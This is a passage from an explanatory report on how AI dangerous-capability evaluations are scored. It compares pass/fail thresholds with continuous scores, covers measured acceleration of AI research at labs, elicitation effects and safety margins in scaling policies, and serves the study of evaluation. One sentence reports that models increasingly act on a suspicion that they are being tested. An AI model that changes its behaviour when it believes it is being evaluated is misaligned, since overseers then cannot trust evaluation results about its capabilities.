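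where *b* is the task's difficulty and *a*, its discrimination, is how sharply success rises with ability. METR's curve has the same form, but METR sets a task's difficulty from human working time, while item response theory estimates it from which models succeed.

If every task has the same discrimination, the number solved determines the ability estimate, so on a single fixed suite the method only changes the spacing of the scores. If discriminations differ, the estimate also depends on which tasks a model solved. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that two models with equal accuracy can then receive different estimates. They also object that the theory treats errors as random, whereas AI models respond systematically to factors such as phrasing and settings. If a developer changes its prompts between releases, the effect could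 wrongly appear as a change in ability.

The research organisation Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together. A model ranks higher if it scores well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, provided that other models' results link the tests. The scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

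A general index can miss a change in one dangerous capability. If a model improved sharply in virology but advanced at the usual pace in mathematics and programming, the ECI might barely move. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore estimates four abilities per model. An evaluator could instead build a separate scale from cyber or biology tasks, though fewer tests would connect the models.

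### How evaluators have looked for acceleration

The most systematic search for acceleration is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning coding problems. Epoch AI tested eight kinds of trend on each measure, from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. It fitted each trend to the early data, checked its predictions for the following months, then added another observation and repeated the process.

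Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit was one straight line for ordinary models and another, rising two to three times as fast, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several curved trends fit almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. WeirdML showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, and Epoch AI warns that its statistical power was limited.

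Even where the measures both show progress speeding up, they give different sizes and dates for the change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best ECI score became 90% faster in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon became 40% faster in October 2024.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more basic objection. An index point near the top of the ECI need not represent the same gain in ability as one near the bottom, because the spacing comes from the statistical model. The post adds that the ECI and METR's horizon could both show acceleration because they share a measurement error. Stretching the upper part of any scale turns a straight trend into an accelerating one, so an analyst claiming acceleration should check that it appears on several reasonable scales.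 Stretching doesn't change threshold verdicts, because it moves the scores and the threshold together.

METR's figure of 1.9 for the acceleration at Anthropic is a ratio of two slopes on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. It comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and compares growth since October 2025 with growth before then. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports these figures:

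| Analysis | How many times as fast as before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The alternative analyses gave a wider range than the statistical interval, so quoting only the interval understates the uncertainty. METR suggests that the estimate may fall to 1.4 because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

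The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. Adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and, in his view, made that reading untenable. The jump had already been disputed in the spring, when a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two* pointed out that the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was back on the old trend. When the latest model scores above the trend line, only later releases can show whether the trend has become steeper.

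The same investigation produced a clear example of a threshold result that left out a useful number. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two, and it considered an overall figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

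Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

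A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true: AI could be sustaining a pace that would otherwise have slowed, or a modest acceleration could have begun without yet showing in the index. A steady index over only a few releases can rule out a large change of pace but not a small one.

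Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that its method reliably detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months in simulated data. But the simulated acceleration started at a single breakpoint, and Epoch AI notes that a real one might be more gradual. METR had about a year of real scores from Anthropic after the suspected change, including those of unreleased models, and its alternative analyses still ranged from almost no acceleration to nearly threefold.

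### Saturated suites and new tests

A suite is saturated when models solve nearly all of it, and scores then stop showing improvement. Suppose each release raises the log-odds of solving a typical task by one. Starting from 50%, the scores would be 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The gains shrink from 23 points to 3, which looks like a slowdown even though the pace is constant. Converting the scores to log-odds restores the even spacing, but the estimates are still less precise near 100%. With 200 tasks, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.14 at a score of 50% and 0.53 at 98%.

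METR ran into this problem within weeks of expanding its suite. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, it reported that there were relatively few tasks left that the latest models couldn't do, and in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) it called the suite "nearly saturated".

When a developer replaces a saturated test suite, scores from successive models can't be compared unless the developer links the old scores to the new ones. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. A reader who saw only an earlier model's 90% on the old test and the 39% on the new one might think the models had got worse.

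The fix is to run at least one model on both suites. Suppose that all tasks within a suite are equally difficult, that model C solves 90% of the old suite and 30% of the new one, and that model D takes only the new suite and solves 50%:

1. Set the difficulty of the old suite to zero. Model C's ability is then ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20.
2. Its score of 30% on the new suite has log-odds of −0.85, so the new suite's difficulty is 2.20 + 0.85 = 3.05.
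3. Model D has even odds on the new suite, so its ability is 3.05. On the old suite it would be expected to score about 95%.

A developer that switches suites also needs to convert its score threshold. A model that scores exactly 50% on the old suite would score less than 5% on the new one, so keeping the threshold at 50% would make it far more permissive.

Connecting the two suites adds error. If each suite has 200 independent tasks, the standard error of the new suite's difficulty is about 0.28, or roughly 7 percentage points for a model that scores around 50%. This error shifts every model that took only the new suite in the same direction, so it can look like a sudden jump at the changeover. It affects comparisons between D and models that took only the old suite, but not the comparison between C and D, because both took the new one.

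Developers should link the old suite to the new one before the old one saturates. If model C had solved 99% of the old suite instead of 90%, the estimate of its ability on that suite would have been three times as uncertain. Running several older models on both suites also helps, although their errors are partly correlated because they attempt the same tasks. If the two suites test different skills, such as finding flaws in old software and attacking networks, no amount of data will put their scores on a meaningful common scale.

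### What has been measured and what is only derived

No published study appears to have compared forecasts from threshold verdicts with forecasts from continuous scores on the same series of real AI models. The forecasting and power figures for four, eight and sixteen releases follow from the assumptions stated with them. Researchers have measured some of the relevant quantities, including the width of METR's intervals and the effect of different trend fits. Epoch AI's test of eight trends comes closest to the missing comparison because it checks forecasts against later models, but all eight trends use scores rather than threshold verdicts.

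A few of Epoch AI's published figures are enough for an illustration. Epoch AI lists four reasoning models that each set a record on the ECI:

| Model | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 |

With an invented threshold of 150, the verdict is "not crossed" all four times, as in the example of the four releases. A straight line fitted to the scores rises by about 16 points a year. It predicts a score of 156 for 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154. The prediction has a 95% interval from about 143 to 168 and gives a 91% chance of a score above 150.

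That is one forecast, made in hindsight with a convenient threshold. Epoch AI also calculated these scores afterwards, partly from benchmarks that didn't exist in April 2025. And because the list includes only record-setting models, its scores can only rise. A proper study would use only the scores available at each date, forecast whether the next model would cross each of many thresholds, and compare the errors of the two methods. METR and Epoch AI both publish enough data to attempt this.

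## Where successive models differ from patients in a trial

Until someone runs that study, the case for applying the trial result to AI depends on how closely a series of models resembles a group of patients.

### Hundreds of patients, a handful of models

Li and colleagues' simulated trials compared 500 people on a drug with 500 on placebo. Random assignment made the two groups alike in everything except the treatment, so researchers could attribute a difference in decline to the drug. A developer has perhaps four or eight models, built by the same teams with much of the same data and code. It has no control group and often no treatment, because it usually wants to know how capable the newest model is or how fast the series is improving.

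If the only question is whether the newest model is below a threshold, the loss of statistical power found in trials disappears, because the developer isn't estimating a difference between groups.

A threshold loses more statistical power when it is used to measure improvement across only a few models. Patients start at different distances from a diagnosis, so some are always close to it, and a drug that slows everyone's decline changes how many reach it. Even a cut-off that only 7% of patients pass keeps 27% of the continuous score's efficiency. If four successive models all score below the threshold, as in a trial where nobody is diagnosed, their pass/fail results provide almost no information about how fast models are improving.

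The lack of a control group is as much a problem for scores as for pass/fail verdicts. If progress speeds up after a developer adopts a new training method, we can't tell from either one whether the method was responsible, because the chips, data and staff probably changed too.

Some evaluations, such as uplift trials, do have a treatment. Researchers randomly assign novices to attempt laboratory work with or without a model's help. The participants correspond to the patients and the model to the drug, so a threshold loses as much statistical power as it would in a drug trial. If a trial has 100 participants and researchers record only who scored more than one standard deviation above the average, it has about the same power as a trial with 44 participants and full scores. This assumes that scores are roughly normal and that the model helps everyone a little. If it helps a few people enormously,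 a well-placed threshold could lose less power.

### A new system at every visit

A repeated-measures analysis compares each patient's scores with that patient's earlier scores, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as education. But a successor model is a new system, even if it shares a name with the previous one. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

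These reversals make a comparison less precise. Suppose the successor to the 45% model solves 55% of the same 200 tasks:

| Tasks the old model solved and the new one fails | Standard error of the 10-point gain | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 points | 4.7 |
| 20 | 3.8 points | 2.6 |
| 40 | 5.0 points | 2.0 |

With 40 reversals, testing both models on the same tasks is no more precise than testing them on separate ones. Reversals therefore reduce the advantage of scores but don't remove it, because an analyst who has only one overall pass/fail verdict per model can't compare the models task by task.

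A trend line is also harder to justify for models than for patients. A patient's disease progresses in the same brain between visits, while a developer can change a model's size, data and training method between releases. Threshold crossings are less lasting in models too. Generation Study 1 counted a diagnosis only if it held at two consecutive visits, but a developer may release a large model that crosses the threshold and, a month later, a small, cheap one that scores below it, and both results can be correct.

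### Cheap repetition

Developers can run a model on the same test as often as they can afford, whereas a patient who took the same memory test fifty times in an afternoon would get tired and learn the answers. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, ten attempts at each of the 200 cyber tasks would cost about $20,000.

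More testing reduces the loss from using a threshold when a developer wants a verdict on one model, because fewer models land on the wrong side by chance, but it increases the loss when the developer wants to compare models. Suppose the older model has a true success rate of 40%, the newer one has 55%, and the threshold is a score of 60%. The newer model crosses by chance about 8% of the time with 200 independent tasks but almost never with 2,000, so with 2,000 tasks the two verdicts would practically always agree, while the chance that a test on the scores detects the gap rises from 86% to nearly 100%.

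Repetition doesn't reduce the variation between releases, or the systematic effects of wording and settings that Jo and Wilson describe. If a prompt format lowers a model's score by five points, a thousand reruns in that format will give a very precise estimate that is still five points too low. The money would be better spent on varying the format.

### Why a failure shows less than a success

Elicitation is the largest difference between models and patients. If a trial gives both groups the same memory test in a noisy room, both groups' scores fall, but the comparison between them may still be fair. A dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to measure what a model could do for a determined attacker, so poor testing conditions bias the result.

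One verified success shows that a model has a capability. A failure may mean that it lacks the capability, or that the testers gave it weak tools or too small a budget. For example, *RangeFactory* (2026), which includes a benchmark of simulated network attacks, limits each run to 300 turns and one hour. It counts refusing, stopping early and running out of budget as failures, so a model that declined to attack gets the same result as one that tried and couldn't.

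A model's failure is more reassuring the more often the same procedure succeeds with a model known to have the capability, which Kaur calls a positive control. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that a model can carry out a certain attack, and scoring errors produce a false success 1% of the time.

| Chance that the test brings out a capability the model has | Probability that the model is capable, after a failure | Probability that the model is capable, after a success |
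|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 99% |
| 30% | 41% | 97% |

With weak elicitation, a success is still close to conclusive, but a failure only lowers the probability that the model has the capability from 50% to 41%. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on those models. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should publish capability results as lower bounds and disclose the elicitation they used.

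Tests that vary the computing budget give some of the clearest measurements of how much elicitation matters. When AISI raised the budget on its narrow cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated 80% time horizon of the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Under an eight-hour threshold, the result would have changed from "not crossed" to "crossed" without further training. The exact figure is uncertain, since AISI noted in an earlier analysis that its longer estimates relied on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

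The token budget also changed the trend, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Among models released over the previous year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

The effect varies a great deal between subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared six models' scores at typical published budgets with their scores at larger ones:

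| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

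The two software benchmarks already had large token budgets, which may explain their small gains, but HealthBench scores barely improved even with more than 600 times as many tokens. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit many answers and gave credit if any was right, and in half of the runs they told the model whether each answer was correct. These rules would be generous for an exam but are fairly realistic for a cyberattack, where the attacker can often see whether an exploit worked.

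A model's score also depends on its harness, the program that lets it run commands and use tools. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found that, at the standard time limits, OpenAI's models scored much higher with the Codex harness than with Terminus-2. Extending the limits by up to 32 times closed most of the gap, so Codex had mainly made the models faster. A developer that changed harnesses between releases could mistake this gain for an improvement in the model.

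Better elicitation rarely overturns a verdict of "crossed", so a developer that keeps only that verdict loses little when elicitation improves. A verdict of "not crossed" is more likely to change. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. In AISI's tests, success rates rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. If this model followed that pattern, it would gain about 5.4 percentage points per doubling and pass a 20% threshold at around 14 million tokens. A developer could predict that crossing from success rates recorded at several smaller budgets, but not from a record of "not crossed" alone.

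Elicitation can also improve after a model's release. Shah and colleagues warn that if outsiders find a way to greatly strengthen a deployed model through ordinary access, users will suddenly gain capabilities that nobody has tested for safety.

Models also increasingly act on a suspicion that they are being tested, which makes both scores and pass/fail verdicts less reliable. Cheema reports that the share of Anthropic's audit transcripts showing this behavior rose from 32% for Claude Opus 5 to 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2.

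### Who chooses the endpoint

Drug companies have a financial interest in their results too, which is one reason trials fix their main endpoint in advance. According to Kaur, the modern requirement for pre-registered, adequately powered trials grew out of early failures such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. The planners of Generation Study 1 decided beforehand how to divide the 5% false-positive rate between diagnoses and scores, so they couldn't favour whichever turned out better.

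AI developers choose their own tests and release dates, and sometimes the threshold, as Anthropic did with its 2026 revisions. They also choose how much effort to put into eliciting a model's capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company's framework 75% on whether its elicitation would match that of real attackers. The framework ties the effort to attackers' resources, but doesn't describe its assumptions about those resources in enough detail.

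This freedom can distort a verdict even if every individual test is sound. A model exactly at the 50% threshold passes the 200-task rule-out test about 4% of the time. If a developer tests five such models on fresh tasks, at least one will pass about 18% of the time, and the developer can release that one. Publishing only the lowest of the five scores would also mislead readers, but anyone who had all five could average them.

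Bova and colleagues describe two ways in which commercial pressure could weaken testing. Competition moves resources towards faster releases, leaving fewer good tests for the most severe dangers. Staff facing a deadline may also dismiss an early warning as a false positive and put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal. Their model is theoretical and doesn't show how often either happens. If staff do dismiss a warning, a colleague or regulator who disagrees needs the scores to make the case, so keeping only pass/fail verdicts makes the problem worse. The same pressures are a good reason to set a threshold, since without one a developer can explain away almost any score.

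### Whether danger rises smoothly or in steps

The two Alzheimer's simulations gave different results partly because one derived diagnoses from scores and the other derived scores from diagnoses. For AI, the corresponding question is whether danger grows gradually with ability or appears when a model can complete a whole chain of steps.

If danger grows gradually, a continuous score follows it closely, as in Li and colleagues' simulation. If harm requires every step of an attack, the average score can keep rising while the danger stays near zero, and whether the model completes the whole attack may be the better measure. Unlike a threshold verdict, which the developer computes from the score, a completed attack can add information because it shows that the model can do every step in sequence. The evaluator can still record how often the model completes the attack, which is itself a continuous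 score.

Jo and Wilson describe two models from educational testing that fit these possibilities. In an "AND gate" model, a person needs all the relevant skills to solve a problem, while in an "OR gate" model any one of them is enough. A single network attack is usually closer to an AND gate, since the attacker has to get in, move around and reach the target. An attacker who can choose among many networks is closer to an OR gate, because one weak network is enough.

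Having targets of varying difficulty also makes the danger rise more gradually. Suppose that attacks take 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps, that all steps are equally hard, and that one failure ends an attack:

| Success rate per step | Success on a 40-step attack | Average success across the four lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.01% | 11% |
| 90% | 1.5% | 27% |
| 95% | 13% | 46% |

A developer worried about attacks on a single well-defended target should therefore test whether a model can complete one. A continuous score is more informative than a pass/fail result when the harm would be spread across thousands of ordinary networks.

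Shah and colleagues searched for cases in which a model's score on a task went from chance to above 90% in a single step up in scale, and found only a few. In the two they describe, a set of maths word problems and the Hindsight Neglect test, training compute had grown roughly tenfold or more. They add that the severe harms they worry about involve complex plans, which require reliable performance, so a smaller jump is less alarming. But if an attacker can easily retry, a model that succeeds 30% of the time may be reliable enough. Shah and colleagues also concede that the all-or-nothing measure is often the one that matters. Their survey predates AISI's Zero Energy results, in which success jumped from zero to 100% between two OpenAI models.

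### Cyber, biological and AI research capabilities

For cyberattacks, there is evidence of both gradual progress and sudden success. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on its 32-step corporate network attack. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, and each generation outperformed the one before. The best run, at any budget, reached step 22, so a count of completed attacks would have stayed at zero over those eighteen months. Mythos Preview then completed the attack in April.

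The partial scores gave earlier warning, but only the completed runs showed that a model could take over the whole network. *RangeFactory* reports both measures for its 287 attack chains, in which the model can reach each deeper layer of the network only after breaking into the one before. Even in these chains, partial success can do harm, because an attacker who gets no further than the first machine may still steal the data on it.

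The evidence on biology is more limited. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a trade association's summary of AISI's findings, says that models' knowledge of chemistry and biology is well beyond PhD level and that agents with tools are increasingly useful for parts of biological design. Both findings concern components of a project, and a weapon would also require physical work and many correct decisions.

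In Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2, the time saved nearly doubled, but the teams' reports still got low feasibility ratings. These results are consistent with a step missing from the chain, though they come from a few teams and two models. Uplift trials would be better evidence because they can measure whether people complete the work. The long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, so the question remains open for biology.

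AI research has the strongest case for a gradual measure. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the research work instantly and the rest takes as long as before. Research then goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast:

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

The speed rises smoothly, but each further gain in automation adds more speed than the last. Going from 50% to 55% adds only about 0.2 to the multiple, while going from 90% to 95% adds 10. The formula is crude because it ignores the time and computing power that experiments need. METR's estimate that AI research at Anthropic was going 1.9 times as fast would correspond under this formula to AI doing about 47% of the work. The range across METR's alternative analyses, 1.1 to 2.9, would correspond to 9% to 66%.

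Shah and colleagues treat expert-level AI research as a special threshold because it could allow AI to speed up its own development. They expect capabilities to keep rising fairly smoothly relative to research effort, including effort by AI, but say that progress could look like a sudden jump in calendar time. A pass/fail threshold set at full automation would be crossed too late to give warning of this, because research could already be many times faster by then.

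## Setting a decision rule that keeps the score

Even where danger rises gradually, a developer has to switch its safeguards on at some point, because a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents is either running or not. Developers therefore need a threshold for action and a rule for comparing the score and its uncertainty with that threshold.

### Two rules for the same suite

With the suite of 200 independent tasks and a threshold of 50%, a developer using a plain-score rule clears any model that scores below 50%, so a model can solve up to 99 tasks and still be cleared. Under an upper-bound rule, the developer clears a model only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its true success rate is below 50%. This is the rule-out test from earlier, and it allows up to 87 solved tasks, or about 44%.

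| True success rate | Chance of clearing the model, plain-score rule | Chance of clearing the model, upper-bound rule |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | over 99% | 86% |
| 45% | 91% | 36% |
| 50% | 47% | 4% |
| 52% | 26% | 1% |
| 55% | 7% | 0.1% |

(A rougher calculation that ignores the fact that tasks come in whole numbers gives 29% instead of 26%, and 41% instead of 36%.)

The plain-score rule clears a model at 52%, which is over the threshold, about one time in four. The upper-bound rule almost never does, but it also fails to clear a model at 45%, which is below the threshold, nearly two times out of three. Anyone who prefers the other rule can apply it only if the developer publishes the number of tasks solved, not just "cleared".

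### What each error costs

The right rule depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Let *L* be the cost of clearing a dangerous model and *C* the cost of putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. If *P* is the probability, given the score, that the model's true rate is at or above the threshold, then clearing it has an expected cost of *PL*, and applying safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − *P*)*C*. Clearing is cheaper when

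*P* < *C*/(*C* + *L*).

To calculate *P*, the developer also needs a view of the model before the test. If it starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, the formula gives these rules for the 200 tasks:

| Cost of clearing a dangerous model, compared with unnecessary safeguards | Clear the model if *P* is below | Most tasks it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 99 |
| 9 times as high | 10% | 90 |
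| 19 times as high | 5% | 88 |
| 99 times as high | 1% | 83 |

The plain-score rule makes sense only if the two errors are equally bad. The model that solved 90 tasks has about an 8% chance of having a true solve rate of 50% or higher. A developer should clear that model only if they think releasing a dangerous model would be less than about 12 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards.

Scores from earlier models can change the estimated chance that a new model is at or above the threshold. Suppose the trend in those scores led the developer to expect a true rate of about 52%, with a standard error of 5 points. If the new model then solves 88 tasks, that chance is about 12%, compared with about 5% without the forecast. A developer that had kept only pass/fail verdicts could not make this adjustment.

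Nobody can put exact numbers on the harm from a missed capability or a false alarm, but a miss is fairly clearly worse. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may choose to investigate too many models, because missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running extra tests. A developer may still give too little weight to misses, since it pays for delays and safeguards itself while strangers bear most of the harm from an attack. That is a good reason for a regulator to have a say in the error rate.

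The formula also treats a model at 51% and one at 90% as equally dangerous. If harm grows with ability, the developer should weight each possible success rate by the harm it would cause, which again requires the score.

### Margins in score, computing power and time

A safety margin is the gap between the score that triggers action and the level that the developer believes is dangerous. The upper-bound rule already includes a margin of about 6 points, but this covers only chance variation in which tasks are in the suite. It doesn't cover the possibility that the model will improve before the next test or that users will find better ways to elicit its abilities.

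Suppose the developer expects further training to add up to 5 points before the next test, and better prompts and tools to add up to 6. To stay below 50%, the model's true rate must be below 39% now. Applying the upper-bound rule at 39% allows at most 66 solved tasks, or 33%. The developer could then set three responses to a single test:

| Tasks solved out of 200 | Response |
|---|---|
| 66 or fewer | Release the model and test again on the normal schedule |
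| 67 to 87 | Release it, start preparing safeguards and test again early |
| 88 or more | Apply the safeguards, and remove them only if further tests clear the model |

In its first safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic built a margin into the score threshold for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself and survive without human help. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic reasoned that developers could probably raise a 10% success rate a great deal. The model reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. If the tasks are equally hard, a model that succeeds in only about 7% of its attempts has an even chance of reaching that threshold. The margin was generous, but the company had listed only five example tasks.

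Under the same policy, Anthropic aimed to set its tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, and promised to test after every fourfold increase. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units, so the tests should trigger at 100. If the developer tests the model at 99 units and finds nothing, the next test comes at 396, which leaves room for about another 1.5-fold increase while evaluators finish their work.

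A margin can also be a length of time. The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating results as valid for a limited period, because people often find better prompts and tools soon after a release. If safeguards take six months to build and scores rise by 10 points every six months, a developer with a 50% threshold has to start building them when its models reach 40%.

Converting a margin in effective compute into a margin in time requires a growth rate. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, as in Anthropic's later example, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. If progress is twice as fast, the buffer lasts about five months.

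Turning a compute buffer into a score threshold is harder. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 1 to the log-odds of solving a typical task. If one model scores 50%, a model with a sixth of its compute would then score 31%, so the developer should act at 31%. But if the increase adds 2 to the log-odds, the developer should act at 17%. To choose between those thresholds, the developer has to know how quickly scores will rise near the danger level before it has trained any models there.

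### What replaced the sixfold buffer

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. Smooth improvement is weak assurance for tasks where a single missing step can block success.

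The company dropped the sixfold figure from its policy that month. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in Version 2.2, shows what replaced it:

- Anthropic ran a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation.
- Its staff made informal forecasts of how much test results would improve before the next full assessment.
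- If the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.
- If a model was just barely below, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

The last provision uses the score, because a model just below the threshold gets a different response from one far below it.

Instead of those triggers, Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires risk reports every three to six months and separate analyses of significantly more capable models. The company must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

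A fixed schedule gives less protection when progress speeds up. At ninefold growth a year, effective compute triples in six months. At 1.9 times that pace, the acceleration METR estimated for Anthropic, it would grow about eightfold over the same six months, more than the old buffer. The separate analyses should catch some of these jumps, but they depend on the company's own judgement that a model is significantly more capable or risky.

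Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses an adjustable buffer. Its alert threshold is meant to warn Google if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or change the threshold. The framework now also has "tracked" levels for some risks, which lie below the critical ones and call for proportionate safeguards.

The EU's code of practice lets developers choose the type of safety margin. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers also choose the points that trigger lighter tests, which they can define by time, training compute, stage of development or other measures. The required forecasts can be date ranges or probability distributions, but developers must state the assumptions behind them. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says the safety margin must allow for past gaps in evaluations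 and for the chance that people get around the safeguards.

### Errors over repeated tests

Suppose a developer tests a harmless model on five independent suites, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 23%. If each suite also has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, the overall error rates depend on how the developer combines the verdicts:

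| Rule | Chance of flagging a harmless model | Chance of clearing a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| All five suites must clear the model | 23% | 1 in 3 million |
| At least three must clear it | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One is enough | 1 in 3 million | 23% |

Requiring every suite to clear the model therefore makes wrongful clearance rarer but causes more false alarms. The figure of 1 in 3 million is far too low for real suites, though, because they share sources of error. If weak elicitation hides a capability from all five suites 3% of the time, the developer will wrongly clear at least 3% of dangerous models. The calculation also assumes that the danger would show up on every suite. If it shows up on only one, the chance of wrongful clearance is about 4%.

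When the suites measure the same ability, combining their scores works better than combining their verdicts. Suppose five suites have 200 tasks each and a model's true rate is 45% on all of them. Under the upper-bound rule, all five suites would clear the model only 0.6% of the time. Pooling the 1,000 results and applying the same rule once would clear it 93% of the time, and would still clear a model exactly at the threshold no more than 5% of the time.

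A developer may also test the same model several times, for example every month after its release. Sequential error control keeps the chance of any error across the series within a chosen limit. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides a 5% limit into 1% for each of five planned tests. The lower error rate reduces power. A model can now solve at most 83 of the 200 tasks and still be cleared, so the developer clears a model with a true success rate of 45% only 18% of the time. The sequential probability ratio test described earlier is less wasteful because it adds up the evidence from every trial.

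If no last test is planned, the developer can give each new test half of the remaining allowance. The sixth test then gets less than 0.1%, so almost no score would be low enough to clear a model near the threshold. For successive models, it usually makes more sense to set an error rate for each model and say so, since each release is a separate decision.

Frequent testing takes less work if only models flagged by a quick test get a thorough one. Suppose the quick test misses 1% of dangerous models and flags 30% of harmless ones, while the thorough test misses 4% and flags 10%. If their errors are independent, together they miss about 5% of dangerous models and flag 3% of harmless ones. The quick test can raise many false alarms, but it must miss few dangerous models, because the models it clears don't get the thorough test.

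### Arguments over fixed thresholds

A fixed threshold gives a company's staff a clear requirement to meet before a launch. Anthropic counts this as a success of its old policy, which it says led it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic is judging its own policy and might have built the filters anyway, but its argument is plausible because a launch date is a strong incentive.

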